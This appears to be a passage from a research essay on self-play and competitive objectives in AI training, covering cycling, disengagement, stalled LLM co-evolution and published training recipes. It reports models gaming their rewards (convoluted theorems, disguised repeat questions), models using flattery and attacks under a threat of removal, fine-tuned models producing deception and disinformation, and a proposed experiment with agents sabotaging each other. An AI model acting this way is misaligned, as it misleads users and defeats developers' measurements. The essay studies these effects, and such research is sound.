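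The split also helps to explain why self-play worked so well in chess and Go. In a transitive game, the choice of opponent makes no difference to which agent is best, but it can make a large difference to how fast the learner improves. Chess ratings usually follow the Elo model, in which the probability of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(f(v) − f(w))))

for some positive constant α. The slope of p with respect to the agent's own rating is αp(1 − p), so it is steepest in the even matches that self-play provides. But a ladder of fixed opponents of increasing strength would provide them too, if a developer had one. To the extent that a game is transitive, then, the rival is mainly a way to set the difficulty. A rival that responds to the learner has more to add where strategies counter one another, and that is also where self-play is most likely to go round in circles. *A-PSRO* (2023) notes that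 real games usually have both parts and that gradient-based training often stagnates in the cyclic one.

Dropping relative objectives would not prevent cycling. The hosts and parasites in Avida had absolute objectives, and they too could have cycled if the parasites had lost the ability to infect earlier hosts.

### Telling progress from cycling

A developer can't detect a cycle by looking at the reward, because copies playing a symmetric zero-sum game average zero however good they are. The example above shows how much depends on the choice of yardstick:

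| Round | Agent | Against its copy | Against the previous agent | Against the first agent | Against A, B and C equally |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | A | 0 | – | 0 | −1 |
| 2 | B | 0 | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| 3 | C | 0 | 4 | −1 | 1 |
| 4 | A | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |

Games against the previous agent suggest steady improvement, even though the agent in round 4 is the one that training started with. Games against the first agent make C look like a failure. Only the mixed panel ranks the agents correctly, and even a panel stops being informative once the learner beats everyone on it. Cartlidge (2004), in *Rules of Engagement*, makes the same complaint about evolving populations that compete. The usual graph of fitness over time is uninformative because each individual's fitness depends on its current opponents.

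An absolute objective sometimes makes progress easier to measure. In Deal or No Deal, the rise in average reward was evidence of learning. But where agents crowd each other, all of them can improve without any earning more reward, so a developer needs something like the solo test in Clamity.

### When one side wins every contest

Two copies of one agent stay evenly matched in a symmetric game, but two separately trained populations may not. If every member of one population beats every member of the other, all the winners have the same score and so do all the losers. Selection within each population then has no score differences to act on, so both populations drift. Researchers in evolutionary computing call this disengagement.

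Cartlidge and Bullock (2003), in *Caring versus Sharing*, studied disengagement in a deliberately trivial game called Counting Ones. Each of two populations contained 25 strings of 100 bits, all zeros at first. A string played five random opponents, and whichever string had more ones won a point. The researchers gave one population, the parasites, an advantage over the other, the hosts. Three quarters of the parasites' mutations set a bit to one, compared with half of the hosts'. Without selection, the parasites would drift towards 75 ones and the hosts towards 50. Once the populations separated in their number of ones, they could stay apart until a large, unlikely mutation closed the gap.

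Their remedy, called reduced virulence, is to stop giving the highest fitness to parasites that win the most. Let x be a parasite's score as a share of the best parasite's score, and let v be a setting between 0.5 and 1. The parasite's fitness is

2x/v − x²/v²

which is highest when x = v.

| Parasite's score compared with the best | Fitness at v = 1 | Fitness at v = 0.75 | Fitness at v = 0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
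| 50% | 0.75 | 0.89 | 1 |
| 75% | 0.94 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 100% | 1 | 0.89 | 0 |

At v = 1, a parasite always does better by beating more hosts. At v = 0.75, it does best by winning three quarters as often as the most successful parasite, so some hosts still win, which distinguishes them from the others.

In a typical run with v = 1, the populations disengaged from about generation 150 to 175 and again from 250 to 500, and lost much of what they had gained. When the researchers repeated the run with the same random seed but lowered v to 0.75 at generation 250, the second collapse didn't happen. With v = 0.75 from the start, the populations stayed engaged throughout and both reached a high standard. These runs are illustrative, not averages. However, the researchers could measure real quality in this game by counting the ones, which the algorithm never did.

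Reduced virulence also helped prevent cycling. In a second game, hosts had to match the parasites' bits and parasites had to avoid being matched. Under ordinary competition, the hosts followed the parasites from one strategy to another and back. Cartlidge and Bullock then tried a standard method of preserving variety, in which all the hosts that beat a given parasite share one point. The hosts split into two lasting groups of specialists, each helpless against half of the parasites' play. With reduced virulence (v = 0.5) and no sharing, the hosts became generalists.

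Cartlidge's later thesis reports that reduced virulence beat the only known competing methods on both simple and complex problems. *Dynamically adapting parasite virulence to combat coevolutionary disengagement* (2008) found that in Counting Ones with small populations, rewarding every victory was never the best choice, even when neither side had an advantage. The paper leaves open whether this holds more generally. Large populations that play many opponents disengage less often, so a developer with plenty of computing power may gain less from reducing virulence.

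The best value of v depends on how unequal the two sides are. A low value may leave the populations engaged but stuck at a mediocre level, because parasites that hold back are imperfect opponents. *Autonomous Virulence Adaptation Improves Coevolutionary Optimization* (2011) therefore adjusts v automatically during training, and reports better results than a fixed setting on maze navigation and on sorting networks, which are fixed sequences of comparisons that put a list in order. The formula also can't help populations that have already separated completely. If every parasite wins every game, x is 1 for all of them, so they all have the same fitness whatever the value of v.

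Learning improved when reduced virulence removed the parasites' reward for total victory. The incentive to beat others remained, because a parasite below the target still gained by defeating more hosts.

### Plateaus in language model training

Methods in which one model writes problems for another stall even though they already include a similar safeguard. The writer gets no reward for a problem that the solver always or never gets right.

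Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *R-Diverse*, ran R-Zero's question-writing Challenger and its Solver for five rounds instead of the usual three. They also tested their own modified version, R-Diverse. These are average scores on seven mathematics tests:

| Model size | Untrained | R-Zero, round 3 | R-Zero, round 5 | R-Diverse, round 3 | R-Diverse, round 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 billion parameters | 42.6 | 49.1 | 42.9 | 50.7 | 52.6 |
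| 8 billion parameters | 49.2 | 54.7 | 53.1 | 55.4 | 56.5 |

The smaller R-Zero model lost almost everything it had gained. Li and colleagues attribute this to repetition that R-Zero's penalty for similar questions failed to catch. The penalty compares only the wording of questions within the same batch. A Challenger can avoid it by reusing questions from earlier rounds, or by turning a puzzle about chickens and rabbits into one about cars and wheels that needs the same equations. The measured penalty kept falling while the share of questions that GPT-4o judged equivalent to an earlier one rose from 71% to 84%.

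R-Diverse keeps a record of past questions and penalises new ones that resemble them. It compares methods of solution instead of wording by having another model translate each question into a short program, then measuring how similar the programs are. The Solver also revisits some old questions so that it doesn't forget them. Without the penalty and the revisiting, the smaller model's final score was 49.6 instead of 52.6.

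This delayed the plateau, but five rounds are too few to show that it prevented one. The smaller model gained an average of 2.7 points per round over the first three rounds and about 1 point in each of the last two. The larger model's gains fell from 2.1 points to 0.5. Even in the final round, GPT-4o classified 53% of R-Diverse's questions as repeats.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026), in *Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*, found that R-Zero's question-writer settled into a few templates even earlier, between the first and second rounds. Its questions also became too easy. By the fifth round, only 6.4% of those written by an 8-billion-parameter model fell within the difficulty range R-Zero uses for training. The solver finished with an average of 39.4 on six mathematics tests, barely above the 38.9 it scored before training.

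Their crude remedy is to block, for each batch, a random 15% or 25% of the words and word fragments the question-writer could otherwise use, so no fixed template works for long. In the larger model, with 25% blocked, the share of usable questions rose to 17.6% and the solver's final average rose to 43.8. A 4-billion-parameter model did slightly better with 15% blocked than with no blocking (39.3 against 38.3), but worse with 25% blocked (36.5).

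To check that the questions themselves had improved, Dineen and colleagues took the final sets from the 8-billion-parameter runs and kept only questions whose answers another model had confirmed. They then trained a fresh 4-billion-parameter model on each set. The model trained on the more varied questions averaged 41.3, and the one trained on the ordinary questions averaged 38.2.

They suggest that games avoid this kind of collapse because an opponent in Go can remain difficult only by becoming better at Go, whereas a question can confuse the solver by being badly posed. This is an advantage of competition in a game with fixed rules, but it lies in how results are checked, not in rewarding one player for another's loss.

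### Problems that are hard but useless

A perfect checker isn't enough either. Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, trained a model to prove theorems in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, so a wrong proof never earned a reward. They fixed a set of 3,323 target theorems and asked how many the model could eventually prove. Each round of their method, Self-Guided Self-Play, works as follows:

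1. For every target still unsolved, a Conjecturer writes a simpler problem related to it.
2. A Solver attempts each target and each new problem eight times, and learns from the proofs that Lean accepts.
3. A Guide scores each new problem between 0 and 1 for its relevance to the target and the clarity of its wording.
4. The Conjecturer earns the Guide's score multiplied by a reward for difficulty. If the Solver's success rate is s, the reward for difficulty is 1 − s, or zero if every attempt fails or if s is among the highest 30% in the batch.

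All three roles start from the same 7-billion-parameter model, and the Guide doesn't change during the main training. Suppose a clear problem has s = 0.25 and a Guide score of 0.8, and a convoluted one has s = 0.125 and a Guide score of 0.1. Based on difficulty alone, the convoluted problem would get the higher reward, 0.875 against 0.75. With the Guide, its reward is about 0.09 and the clear problem's is 0.6.

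When the researchers removed the Guide, the Conjecturer learned to write convoluted problems like these. More than 80% of its problems eventually had conclusions that joined several statements with "or", compared with less than 10% of the targets, and the average conclusion grew to nearly ten times as long as a target's. The Solver had more problems to learn from than before, and they were neither impossible nor trivial, but it proved fewer of the targets.

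Other versions show that the Conjecturer's problems had to be relevant to the targets and had to change as the Solver improved. A Conjecturer that saw no targets and had no Guide did no better than ordinary reinforcement learning on the targets alone. One that saw the targets but was never trained did better, but the Solver soon mastered the kinds of problem it could write, and the supply of useful ones shrank.

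Bailey and colleagues also observed something close to disengagement, even though the Solver and Conjecturer were not competing. With a different learning algorithm, the Solver's attempts at each problem became nearly identical, so it solved the problem either every time or never. The Conjecturer then received no reward and stopped learning.

The full method eventually proved more of the target theorems than a related model with 671 billion parameters. The large model had four attempts at each theorem, while the small one trained on the same theorems for about 200 rounds, with some 1,600 attempts at each, and a theorem counted as proved if any attempt succeeded. The result shows that a long curriculum can greatly improve a small model's performance on a chosen set of problems, but it doesn't show that the small model is better at mathematics overall.

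The comparison with ordinary reinforcement learning is more informative. That method left 1,346 of the theorems unproved after 4 million attempts, and Self-Guided Self-Play proved almost a tenth of these after 8 million. Bailey and colleagues fitted a curve to each run to estimate where it would level off. The estimate was 67.1% of the theorems for the full method and 65.5% without the Guide. They advise caution about differences within 1.1%, and this one is only slightly larger. The type of curve they used always levels off, so the fit can't show whether progress would stop, but it does suggest that about a third of the theorems would remain unproved for a very long time.

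### What runs out

Difficulty alone explains few of these failures:

| Failure | Are rewards still informative? | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cycling in rock-paper-scissors | Yes | Strategies that the agent has not already learned and abandoned |
| Disengagement | No | An opponent that the losing side can sometimes beat |
| R-Zero's repeated questions | Partly | Questions that need a new method |
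| Convoluted theorems | Yes | Problems that help with the targets |
| AdA's plateau | Less and less | Richer tasks and a larger network |

In most of these cases, the learner ran short of problems that were both new and useful, though it still had plenty of problems. Disengagement fits this description less well, because a useful next step existed but the populations could no longer find it. Errors also contributed in R-Zero. Dineen and colleagues found that by the last round only 32% to 39% of the question-writer's own answers were correct, with or without their remedy. AdA did better with a larger network, which more tasks alone would not have provided.

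*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveyed 1,250 papers on systems that help improve themselves, and concluded that open-ended self-improvement was still limited by computing power, by collapses like these and by the need for some outside source of evidence. It found the strongest improvement where the check on results was strongest. Formal proof was the strongest check, and a model's opinion of its own work was the weakest. Bailey and colleagues' experiment also shows that checking whether an answer is correct doesn't establish whether the question was worth asking.

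The curricula that lasted longer relied on something outside the learner to determine what was useful to learn. SPADE gave its designer human-written documents. Self-Guided Self-Play used theorems taken largely from human mathematics, plus a scoring guide that the researchers had revised after reading the problems from a long trial run. A competitive game has a built-in test, because a new strategy is useful if it wins. That is why self-play in Go could continue for so long without help, and also why it taught only Go.

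Stronger opposition would not have fixed the failures in language model training. Without the Guide, the Conjecturer earned more the less often the Solver succeeded, provided it sometimes did, and this led to the convoluted theorems. Bailey and colleagues improved the curriculum by adding the Guide, which judged what the Solver needed to learn. They expect that even this would fall short on the hardest problems, because the Guide never changes, but the kinds of problem useful to the Solver do.

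## What dropping relative objectives would cost a developer today

A developer that never rewards one agent for another's losses would lose nothing by dropping relative objectives. Most of the reinforcement learning that language model developers have described in public has no such rewards. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this stage of training, divides the rewards it does use into two kinds: checkable rewards, which a program computes, for instance by running tests on the model's code, and learned rewards, which come from a second model trained on human preferences or labels. The guide recommends checkable rewards wherever the task allows them, because a program always gives the same answer the same score and uses almost no compute, while a learned score is an approximation with flaws that the model can exploit.

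### What the published recipes contain

NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports three stages of reinforcement learning. The first uses checkable rewards in many environments at once, the second trains on long software engineering tasks, and the third uses learned rewards to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with people. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a single stage of checkable rewards, with 16 attempts per task. Its targets include terminal use, office work, mathematics, search, safety and chat, but not playing against other agents. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports both checkable and learned rewards for the larger of its two models and only checkable rewards for the smaller.

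Preference training compares answers. In *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), a judge model reads a conversation and two candidate replies, assesses their strengths and weaknesses, then scores and ranks them. The algorithm compares every pair of replies to a prompt. But the model being trained generates each reply separately, as in ArenaRL, so no reply can make another worse. A developer who banned such comparisons to prevent spite would lose a useful measure of quality without removing any incentive to do harm.

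DeepSeek trained its V4 models by first producing separate experts for different domains, using fine-tuning and GRPO, and then combining their skills in one model. DeepSeek's summary doesn't mention competitive play, but it doesn't name the tasks either, and NVIDIA's *DeepSeek-V4-Pro* model card lists the collection and labelling of the training data as "Undisclosed". Anthropic, Google and OpenAI haven't published comparably detailed recipes for their strongest models. They may or may not train agents against each other, and we can't tell which from a model's skill at negotiation or games.

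Competitive training has a clearer place in research. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models under Data Scarcity* (Yu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) includes systems of competing or cooperating agents among the ways to keep training when human feedback and worked examples run short. The loss from dropping relative objectives could therefore grow if a developer used up its good problems, because games supply new positions for as long as the agents play.

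The cost today depends on which of these cases a developer is in:

| How the developer trains | Can an agent gain by lowering another's score? | What would have to change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Checkable tasks, attempted separately | No | Nothing |
| Preference comparisons between separate answers | Only by influencing how the judge reads the other answer | At most the judging |
| Zero-sum games | Yes | The games |
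| General-sum games scored by winning or rank | Yes | The reward or selection rule |

### The price of replacing zero-sum games

For the third case, the closest thing to an estimate of the loss comes from an October 2026 experiment. In *GAMESMITH*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5 write new two-player games by filling in the rules of three templates: placing pieces on a grid, betting on cards, and trading resources. In one of the grid games, both players place the same mark and whoever completes a line loses. Fixed code assigned the rewards, so every game was zero-sum. A second model then implemented each game from its description alone, and the researchers rejected games in which the two versions disagreed. When they planted errors, only this check caught games in which the loser was declared the winner.

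The process produced 26 new games, and the researchers added the three from SPIRAL. A larger model, Qwen3-32B, played all 29 games against itself, and smaller models learned to imitate its reasoning and moves. Other copies of the smaller models learned from the same number of tokens of Qwen3-32B's correct solutions to ordinary problems in logic, spatial reasoning and mathematics. The table gives average scores on 13 tests of mathematics, knowledge, logic and spatial reasoning. The last column gives the scores of the models trained on games after further reinforcement learning by self-play.

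| Model | Before | Ordinary problems | Games | Games, then self-play |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 45.5 | 60.8 | 62.5 | 64.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 53.5 | 67.2 | 70.3 | 73.1 |
| GLM-4-9B | 54.3 | 61.8 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| Mistral-Nemo | 43.1 | 53.7 | 47.9 | 48.8 |

Using ordinary problems instead of games lowers Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 1.7 points. The model still gains 15.3 points, compared with 17 from imitating games, so most of the benefit came from the teacher's reasoning, regardless of its subject. The loss is 3.1 points for the larger Qwen model and 3.3 for GLM, while Mistral-Nemo scores 5.8 points higher without the games. The average loss across the four models is 0.6 points, but this average isn't very informative because the individual results vary so much.

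Variety may explain part of the games' advantage. With the amount of data fixed, raising the number of game families from 4 to 23 lifted Qwen3-4B-Base from 59.1 to 63.5, a gain more than twice the gap between games and ordinary problems. The ordinary problems came from eight datasets, and a more varied collection might have closed the gap. The games' lead was largest in mathematics (45.7 against 40.6), which they don't teach directly. Li and colleagues say the new games taught more mathematics than SPIRAL's three because many of them require arithmetic to work out who is ahead. That doesn't explain the lead over ordinary problems, since 43% of that data was competition mathematics.

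This first stage doesn't reward the smaller model for winning, so a developer could keep the records of play as examples of good reasoning and still avoid competitive reinforcement learning. Imitating a competitive player might pass on some of its attitudes as well as its skill, but the researchers didn't test for that.

The self-play stage, which does reward winning, added 2.4 points for Qwen3-4B-Base, 2.8 for the larger Qwen model, 0.9 for Mistral-Nemo and 0.3 for GLM. A developer would lose roughly that much by dropping the stage without replacing it. We don't know how replacing it with other training would compare, because every reinforcement learning run in the study used zero-sum self-play and none used the same compute on ordinary problems. The annotated problems all have known answers, so they could be used for training with checkable rewards, although Li and colleagues write that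 they have no further use at this point.

The 2.4-point gain also depends on how the baseline is calculated. With SPIRAL's method, self-play on the same games raised Qwen3-4B-Base only from 62.5 to 62.7. The new method shares information between similar games, which helps when there are hundreds of variants and the model plays each one only a few times. The comparison with imitation also favours self-play somewhat, because the self-play scores come from selected checkpoints (step 120 of 200 for the 64.9) while the imitation scores come from the end of training.

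Self-play also took a lot of compute, with an average run using about 760 GPU hours, compared with about 23 to train a model by imitation. A developer deciding whether to give up self-play should compare it with other uses of that compute.

### When competition lowers performance

Removing competitive pressure can also improve results. In *The Hunger Game Debate*, Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025) had four leading models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4) work on the same task over several rounds, reading each other's proposals. One condition was an ordinary debate. In another, the instructions described a zero-sum game with one winner and included a warning that the loser would be "removed from the platform". A third condition kept the threat but added a fair judge, which commented on each proposal's quality after every round.

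Accuracy in the table is the share of responses that contained the correct answer. Factuality is the share of claims that web searches supported, with half credit for partly true claims. The figures in brackets are scores for boasting, inflammatory language, personal attacks and flattery, where higher is worse.

| Task | Ordinary debate | With the threat | Threat and fair judge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
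| Difficult search questions (accuracy) | 0.24 (0.07) | 0.20 (0.19) | 0.10 (0.08) |
| Open research questions (factuality) | 0.28 (0.25) | 0.10 (1.15) | 0.21 (0.55) |
| Persuasive essays (factuality) | 0.50 (0.27) | 0.26 (1.18) | 0.36 (0.71) |

The threat did the most damage where no answer was clearly correct. On the essays, the debate also drifted off topic far more often (80.7% of cases, against 14.7%). The judge improved factuality, but not to the level of the ordinary debate, and it halved accuracy on the search questions. Ma and colleagues suspect that the judge's comments discouraged the guesses that hard searches require.

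These results come from changing instructions, with no change to any model's weights, so they can't show what a model learns from a relative objective. The models may simply have been acting out the part of desperate contestants. The instructions also combined rivalry with the threat of removal. A version that removed any agent scoring below a fixed mark, regardless of how the others did, would help to separate the two. Even without that distinction, the result is useful to a developer running teams of agents, because telling the agents that only one could survive made their work worse.

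El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, did change the weights. They had two 8-billion-parameter models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts. Each model wrote two messages for each product, candidate or news story, and 20 simulated people chose between them. The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the messages the majority preferred. They tested the fine-tuned models against the originals on new material and had GPT-4o check the messages for harmful content.

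| Task and type of harm | Model | Gain in win rate (points) | Messages with that harm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.1 | 0.9% → 1.4% |
| Sales, misrepresentation | Llama | 6.3 | 2.3% → 2.4% |
| Elections, disinformation | Qwen | 2.4 | 5.7% → 7.0% |
| Elections, disinformation | Llama | 4.2 | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media, disinformation | Qwen | 5.4 | 1.7% → 4.0% |
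| Social media, disinformation | Llama | 2.8 | 7.8% → 6.6% |

Harm usually rose, but not in proportion to success. Llama's sales pitches improved most and became only slightly less honest, while Qwen's became less honest without selling better. The paper's abstract makes harm and success look more closely linked than they were, because it pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing from a different training run. Its most striking figure, a 188.6% rise in disinformation (from 1.7% of posts to 4.8%), does come from the same run as the engagement gain it is paired with. That run used a second training method, which also taught Qwen to predict the audience's reasoning.

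The relative objective probably didn't cause the deception. The model wrote its two messages separately, so neither could damage the other, and a message could win only by appealing more to the audience. One trained model described a watch case as silicone, although the product description didn't mention the material. If customers had rated each pitch by itself, the invented detail might have raised the rating just as well. El and Zou didn't train a model on such ratings, so this is untested, but the more likely cause is rewarding approval without checking the facts. A developer who switched from comparisons to individual ratings would still have that problem.

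### An experiment that would measure the cost

Neither GameSmith nor these studies changed λ while keeping everything else the same. GameSmith's trading games would be a good place to test this. Each player holds resources that it values privately, and the player whose holdings grow more in value wins. A trade that adds 3 to a player's own holdings and 5 to its rival's leaves both richer but puts the player behind. If the developer rewarded growth directly, using R1 = X + λY, the same trade would be worth −2 at λ = −1, 3 at λ = 0 and 8 at λ = 1.

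At λ = −1 no trade can benefit both players, just as no deal could in Deal or No Deal, so the game would need to let players score by themselves, for example by solving programming problems that a program can check. Players would also need a way to harm each other at some sacrifice to themselves, such as spending a turn to corrupt the rival's files, and a way to defend against it. A supporter of relative objectives would expect the attacks to teach careful programming, and the game should make that possible.

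The developer would train copies of one model at each of the three values of λ, both against a frozen copy of the starting model and against a copy that keeps learning. That makes six versions. A seventh should practise the programming problems alone, with the difficulty adjusted so that it solves about half. This last version supplies the comparison that GameSmith lacks. The positions on self-play predict different results:

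| Position | Expected result on new tasks |
| --- | --- |
| Learning needs competition | λ = −1 with a learning opponent eventually beats everything else |
| Learning needs the right difficulty | Solo practice keeps up with the best of the other versions |
| Learning needs other learners | λ = 0 with a learning opponent matches λ = −1, and both beat frozen opponents and solo practice |

Differences in reward scale, tuning and compute could spoil the comparison. If the two players' scores vary independently and by the same amount, X − Y and X + Y each have twice the variance of X, so rewards at λ = −1 and λ = 1 are typically about 41% larger than at λ = 0. Unless the algorithm rescales them, the developer will partly be testing the learning rate. Each version should be tuned with the same effort, since the choice of baseline alone moved GameSmith's result by 2.2 points. When matching compute,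 the developer should count the opponent's moves, which provide training data only in self-play.

The main measure should be performance on programming, mathematics and tool use outside the game, because a version could beat the others through sabotage rather than skill. The measure should also give partial credit. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes a model whose coverage of tool-use tasks kept improving with further training but whose official benchmark score, which counts only results above a threshold, did not. Anyone who looked only at the official score would have concluded that learning had stopped.

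An experimenter can test for spite by checking whether the model still harms others in new situations where only its own score counts. Sabotage during training is a poor measure, since at λ = −1 it raises the model's reward. The test can also estimate how much the model values others' losses. Suppose it gives up 1 point to make another agent lose 4, but won't give up 2 points for the same effect. By the earlier formula, it is behaving as if λ were between −0.5 and −0.25. If a model trained at λ = −1 behaves in new situations as if λ were 0, it has learned only that sabotage works in one game. The experimenter should also give the untrained model the same test, and check for lies to customers or other third parties, which this measure would miss.

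Finally, the runs must be long enough to compare rates of improvement. Suppose that after 1,000 GPU hours the absolute version scores 70 and gains 2 points with every doubling of compute, while the relative version scores 66 and gains 3. The relative version catches up after four doublings, at 16,000 hours. A developer who stopped at 2,000 hours would conclude that dropping the relative objective does not hurt performance.

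Detecting small differences also requires repeated runs. If scores from identical runs have a standard deviation of 1 point, three runs of each version leave a margin of error of about 1.6 points on the difference between two versions, almost as large as GameSmith's 1.7-point gap. Eight runs of each reduce it to about 1 point. At GameSmith's average of 760 GPU hours per run, eight runs of all seven versions would take about 43,000 GPU hours, three times what the whole study used. Extending three runs each of the absolute and relative versions to 16 times their original length would add another 68,000.
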